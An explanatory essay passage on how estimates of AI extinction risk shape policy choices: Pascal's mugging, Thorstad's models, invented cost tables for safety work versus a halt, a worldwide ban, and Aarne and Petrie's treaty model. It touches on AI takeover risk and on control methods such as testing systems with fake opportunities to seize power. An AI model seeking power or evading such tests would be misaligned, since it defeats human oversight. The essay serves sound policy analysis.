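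Arguments about human extinction can take the same form. An online essay, *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, uses an estimate that the future could contain 10⁵² happy people. If this estimate has a 0.01% chance of being right, the expected number is at least 10⁴⁸. Lowering the probability of extinction by one in 10²⁰ would then be worth 10²⁸ lives, more than a billion billion times the number of people alive today. The essay accepts this conclusion, but others see such numbers as a reason to distrust the method.

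Saying only that a risk is nonzero invites the objection because it gives no probability, so the argument depends entirely on the size of the loss. Such a claim can also support opposite actions. AI has a nonzero chance of destroying humanity and a nonzero chance of saving it from an asteroid that nothing else could stop. Someone who knows only that both chances are above zero can't tell whether to slow AI down or speed it up.

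People who put the risk at 1% or more usually say that this objection doesn't apply to them. People wear seat belts to reduce much smaller risks than that. At 1%, the case for reducing the risk also doesn't depend on 10⁵² future people, since Jones gets very large sums from the value of present lives alone, as do Shulman and Thornley.

One possible answer to the mugger is that a promise becomes less believable as it grows. The philosopher Richard Chappell is inclined to give the mugger's claims a probability that falls in proportion to their size, but he finds the enormous stakes of preventing extinction much more credible. *Contra Thorstad* questions arguments that a probability falls in exact proportion to the stakes. Anyone who doubts this even slightly should assign some probability to a slower fall, which could make the expected value huge again.

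The effect of one person's actions may be tiny even if the risk is large. Suppose $10 billion of research would lower the probability of catastrophe by one percentage point, and a donor gives $1,000 of it. Her share of the research lowers the probability by one in a billion, so she will almost certainly make no difference. If she gives the money only because billions of lives are at stake, her reasoning looks rather like the reasoning for paying the mugger in Pascal's mugging.

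A donor who lowers the risk of catastrophe by one in a billion is in a similar position to a voter, who has little chance of deciding an election even though voters together certainly decide it. Her money is part of an effort that could plausibly work. This makes her different from the victim of Pascal's mugger, who promises an enormous reward in exchange for a wallet, because a million people handing over their wallets would have no better reason to believe him. If a catastrophe would kill 8 billion people, her donation also saves eight lives on average. The comparison with voting is weaker for someone who funds a long-shot idea that nobody else supports. It is least relevant to large governments, whose decisions could change the risk by much more than one in a billion.

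### Can a high risk make prevention less valuable?

David Thorstad, who put the risk from power-seeking AI at about one in five million, has also argued that prevention may be worth less if the risk is high. In *High risk, low reward*, he assumes for the sake of argument that humanity faces a 20% risk of extinction in every century.

Suppose each century of human life has the same value, v, and the risk in each century is r. The expected value of the future is then

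v(1 − r)/r.

If the risk is 20% in every century, the expected value of the future is four centuries' worth of value, compared with 999 centuries' worth if the risk is 0.1%. High risk makes the future less valuable because humanity probably won't last long even if it survives this century.

Now suppose an action removes a fraction f of this century's risk and has no effect on later ones. It raises the chance of surviving this century by f × r. Surviving is worth v/r, which includes this century and everything expected to follow. The value of the action is therefore

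(f × r) × (v/r) = f × v.

Removing a tenth of the risk is worth a tenth of a century of human life, whether the risk is 20% or 2%. But a reduction of a fixed number of percentage points is worth less when the risk is high. Lowering the risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth 100 times as much if it starts at 0.2% as if it starts at 20%.

Thorstad illustrates this with a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts only a weekend, it makes sense to spend a lot on surviving it. If it lasts all year, the person will almost certainly die anyway and would do better to enjoy the time left.

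His result depends on the risk staying high. Some people think humanity is in a "time of perils", a short dangerous period that will end if people survive it. If the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.1% per century after that, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 16 centuries of human life. If the dangerous period lasts 20 centuries, the same reduction is worth only 0.4 of a century. But if the danger lasts one century, the value of removing a tenth of the risk is proportional to the risk, as most people would expect.

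Thorstad doubts that the danger will end soon. Ord and the astronomer Carl Sagan hoped that humanity would grow wise enough to manage its technology, but Thorstad says they explain little about how this would happen. In a model by Aschenbrenner, richer societies buy more safety. Thorstad objects that the model treats consumption as the main source of danger, although most of the worry is about new technology. Countries also tend to rely on one another to pay for shared safety.

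He sets aside the possibility that advanced AI could end the dangerous period by managing the other risks. This is a serious gap in applying his argument to misaligned AI, because many people who worry about it expect a single dangerous transition followed by either catastrophe or lasting safety. That transition may not be short, though, because, as Lifland points out, surviving one dangerous system doesn't stop other developers from building more.

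*Contra Thorstad* offers another reply, which responds to a related paper, *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2024), but also applies here. Suppose there is a 10% chance that humanity could ever reach a state with almost no risk and, if it could, a 10% chance that it would get there after avoiding the present danger. The value of preventing extinction is then one hundredth of what it would be if lasting safety were guaranteed, but that is still enormous if the future could contain 10⁵² people.

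In an online discussion, Thorstad agreed that under many assumptions, even a one-in-a-million chance of a strong time of perils can make prevention astronomically valuable. He added that critics don't need a single decisive objection, because several objections could each reduce the total by a few orders of magnitude. An argument that depends on a one-in-a-million chance of lasting safety begins to look like Pascal's mugging, while one that depends on a 10% chance does not.

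Thorstad's argument has little effect on the calculations of Jones or of Shulman and Thornley, which rely mainly on benefits to people alive now. Even in his model, removing a tenth of the risk is worth as much as ten years of human life across the whole world. That would justify a large safety budget, but not neglecting every other problem.

### From research to a halt

A person's estimate of the risk affects which policy to choose as well as how much to spend. In the example below, which uses invented figures, a catastrophe is a loss of 100 units. Extra safety work costs 1 unit and halves the probability of catastrophe. A long halt to AI development costs 20 units, mostly in lost benefits, and reduces the probability by 90%. Each entry is the cost of the policy plus the remaining expected loss, so the lowest number in each row is the best choice.

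| Probability if people do neither | Carry on | Extra safety work | Halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | **1** | 1.5 | 20.1 |
| 5% | 5 | **3.5** | 20.5 |
| 20% | 20 | **11** | 22 |
| 50% | 50 | 26 | **25** |
| 95% | 95 | 48.5 | **29.5** |

With these figures, extra safety work becomes worthwhile when the risk reaches 2%, and a halt becomes the best choice at about 48%. This fits what people usually recommend. Those who put the risk at a few percent ask for more research and testing, while those who think catastrophe is nearly certain want development to stop.

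The thresholds depend on the other numbers, though. If the downside of a halt were only 5 units, a halt would be the best choice from 10% upwards. If safety work removed 95% of the risk, a halt would never be the best choice, even for someone certain of catastrophe without either policy. Two people with the same estimate of the risk can therefore disagree about a halt. Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about using such estimates in policy also apply here, because the result changes so easily.

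The probabilities in the table assume that people do neither of these things. Someone who used an overall estimate instead would count some of the benefit of safety work twice. Suppose a person's overall estimate is 10% because she expects governments to impose a halt. If she concludes from the 10% that a halt is unnecessary, she removes the reason for her low estimate.

### The case for a ban

Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to agree on a worldwide ban on developing superintelligence. Their case follows fairly directly from their estimate of the risk. If superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would almost certainly kill everyone, people would lose much less from a ban than it seems, because without one nobody would survive to enjoy the cures and wealth that it delays.

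They don't think more research during a race would be an adequate substitute. Researchers would still have only one chance, and companies would keep making their systems more powerful. A ban in one country wouldn't be enough either, since a system built anywhere could kill people everywhere. But if governments believed this, they would have a selfish reason to comply, because the country that won the race would be destroyed along with the rest.

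A ban would have to last until researchers knew how to build superintelligence safely. Yudkowsky thinks they could probably learn this with enough time, so he isn't proposing to give up the technology forever. But better chips and methods would make a ban harder to enforce each year. If the ban collapsed after a decade with little progress on alignment, it would only have delayed the catastrophe.

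Someone whose estimate is well below 95% can also support a ban if they think safety work is likely to fail and waiting would sacrifice little. But they can't use Yudkowsky and Soares's argument that a ban sacrifices almost nothing, because with a 10% risk there is a 90% chance that AI would have turned out well, and a ban would delay all the benefits.

### When 10% and 80% lead to different policies

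People who put the risk at 10% and people who put it at 80% can be allies for a long time. Both may want companies to test their systems, report accidents and protect dangerous models from theft, and both would oppose someone who says there is nothing to worry about. The difference in their estimates hardly matters as long as the policies they support are cheap and fairly safe.

The size of the risk matters much more when regulation has serious risks of its own. A worldwide ban might require one authority to control most of the world's computing power, and that authority could become a permanent tyranny. Countries might go to war over suspected violations, or the most careful companies might obey the ban while reckless ones continue in secret.

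Suppose, using invented figures, that a strict worldwide ban would remove three-quarters of the risk from misaligned AI but would itself carry a 10% risk of an equally bad disaster. If the two risks are independent, the total risk changes as follows.

| Risk from AI without the ban | Total risk with the ban |
|---|---|
| 80% | 28% |
| 10% | 12% |

The first person should support the ban and the second should oppose it, even if they agree on every fact about the ban and care equally about human survival. With these figures, anyone who puts the risk from AI above about 13% should support the ban, including people who think a catastrophe is less likely than not.

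The second person could change her mind if the ban became safer, for instance if several countries shared control of it. The first person might accept a weaker policy if the strict one had no chance of passing. But agreeing that the risk is serious no longer settles their differences.

### Is 10–20% acceptable?

In 2023 Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, gave a talk about how companies might align very powerful AI if it arrived soon. The plan relied on fairly simple methods, such as using AI systems to help people check one another's work, and presenting a system with fake but realistic opportunities to seize power. Shlegeris later regretted how calmly he had presented the plan. He thought the chance of AI takeover would be 10–20% if companies followed such a plan and deployed transformative AI within ten years.

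He called this a totally unacceptable risk for companies to impose on the world by themselves. He wrote that the benefits of advanced AI could be massive, but not massive enough to justify that much risk just to get them a decade sooner. He had lost sight of this partly because his own estimate used to be much higher, and partly because arguing so often with people who were more pessimistic had made 10–20% feel low.

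Shlegeris compared building AI now with building it more carefully later. He thought people might aim for a risk of around 1% by spreading the automation of research over a decade instead of a year and requiring much better evidence that systems were safe.

Rough arithmetic supports him. Suppose waiting ten years would lower the risk from 15% to 1%, and that a takeover would kill all 8 billion people. Waiting would then save an average of 1.1 billion lives. About 60 million people die each year, so even if AI could have prevented all of those deaths, the delay would lead to about 600 million deaths. If waiting lowered the risk only from 5% to 1%, it would save an average of 320 million lives, and whether that exceeded the lives lost to the delay would depend on how many deaths AI could prevent.

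Jones had earlier studied whether faster economic growth could justify a risk of extinction, and found that fairly large risks could be worth taking if AI also made people live longer. An online extension of that work, *‘The AI Dilemma’*, adds the option of pausing deployment to work on safety. It also allows for some economic growth without advanced AI, which weakens the case for accepting a high risk because people have other ways to become richer.

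Shlegeris still thought the plan was worth developing. He thought companies would probably do something even riskier, in which case a plan with a 10–20% chance of takeover would be an improvement. He saw it as a plan for dire circumstances that people should try to avoid. A risk of that size can therefore be a good reason both to object to a company going ahead and to help the company if it goes ahead anyway.

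### What would make countries keep an agreement?

A slower approach may require rival countries to trust each other. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) examines AI chips with a built-in processor that could prove what the chips had been used for or block forbidden uses. The paper also calculates how high the risk from an AI race would have to be for two countries to keep an agreement that limits AI development.

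In their model, each country gets a value of 1 if both keep the agreement. If one breaks it, an unrestricted race begins. The winner gets a value of U, provided that the race doesn't end in catastrophe, and the loser gets 0. Let p be the probability that the race ends in catastrophe for both sides, and w the probability that the country that cheats first would win a race that doesn't. Neither country gains by cheating if

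U × (1 − p) × w < 1.

Aarne and Petrie suggest a p of at least 10% and a U of up to 1.5, meaning that victory is worth at most 50% more than continued peace. With those values, cheating is worthwhile only if the cheater has at least a 74% chance of winning. The table shows how this threshold changes with other values.

| Probability that a race ends in catastrophe | Limit if U = 1.5 | Limit if U = 2 |
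|---|---|---|
| 0% | 67% | 50% |
| 10% | 74% | 56% |
| One in three | 100% | 75% |
| 50% | 100% | 100% |

A limit of 100% means that no country would gain by cheating, even if it were certain to win. Aarne and Petrie state that this happens when p is above 1/U, but their own inequality gives

p > 1 − 1/U.

The two formulas give the same threshold only when U is 2. When U is 1.5, the correct threshold is 33%, but theirs is 67%. When U is 4, the correct threshold is 75%, but theirs is 25%, which would make the agreement look much safer than it is.

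A moderate risk therefore helps little, since raising p from 0% to 10% raises the limit by only six or seven percentage points. Quick detection can matter more. If the other country would discover cheating almost at once, the cheater's chance of winning would be close to 50%, and with a U of 1.5 the agreement would hold even if AI posed no risk. Yudkowsky and Soares believe catastrophe is nearly certain. If p were 95%, for example, no country would gain by cheating unless it valued victory more than 20 times as much as peace.

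The probability in this model assumes an uncontrolled race, so it should be higher than an overall estimate. Aarne and Petrie chose 10% partly because AI researchers had given a median estimate of 5% in AI Impacts' 2023 survey, and that estimate presumably allowed for some cooperation. Their 10% covers war and misuse as well as loss of control over AI.

Persuading a country to join may be harder than persuading it to stay. If the leading country has an 80% chance of winning and U is 1.5, it has a reason to join only if it thinks the risk of catastrophe is above about 17%. The trailing country could offer concessions to make joining more attractive.

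In the model, defeat is no better than extinction. A country that expects to survive a defeat has less to lose by cheating, so it would need a stronger reason to keep the agreement. The two governments may also disagree about the risk, and each will act on its own estimate. Suppose both think they would have a 70% chance of winning if they cheated first, and U is 1.5. A government that puts the risk at 40% will keep the agreement, but one that puts it at 1% will break it, and both countries will then be in the race.
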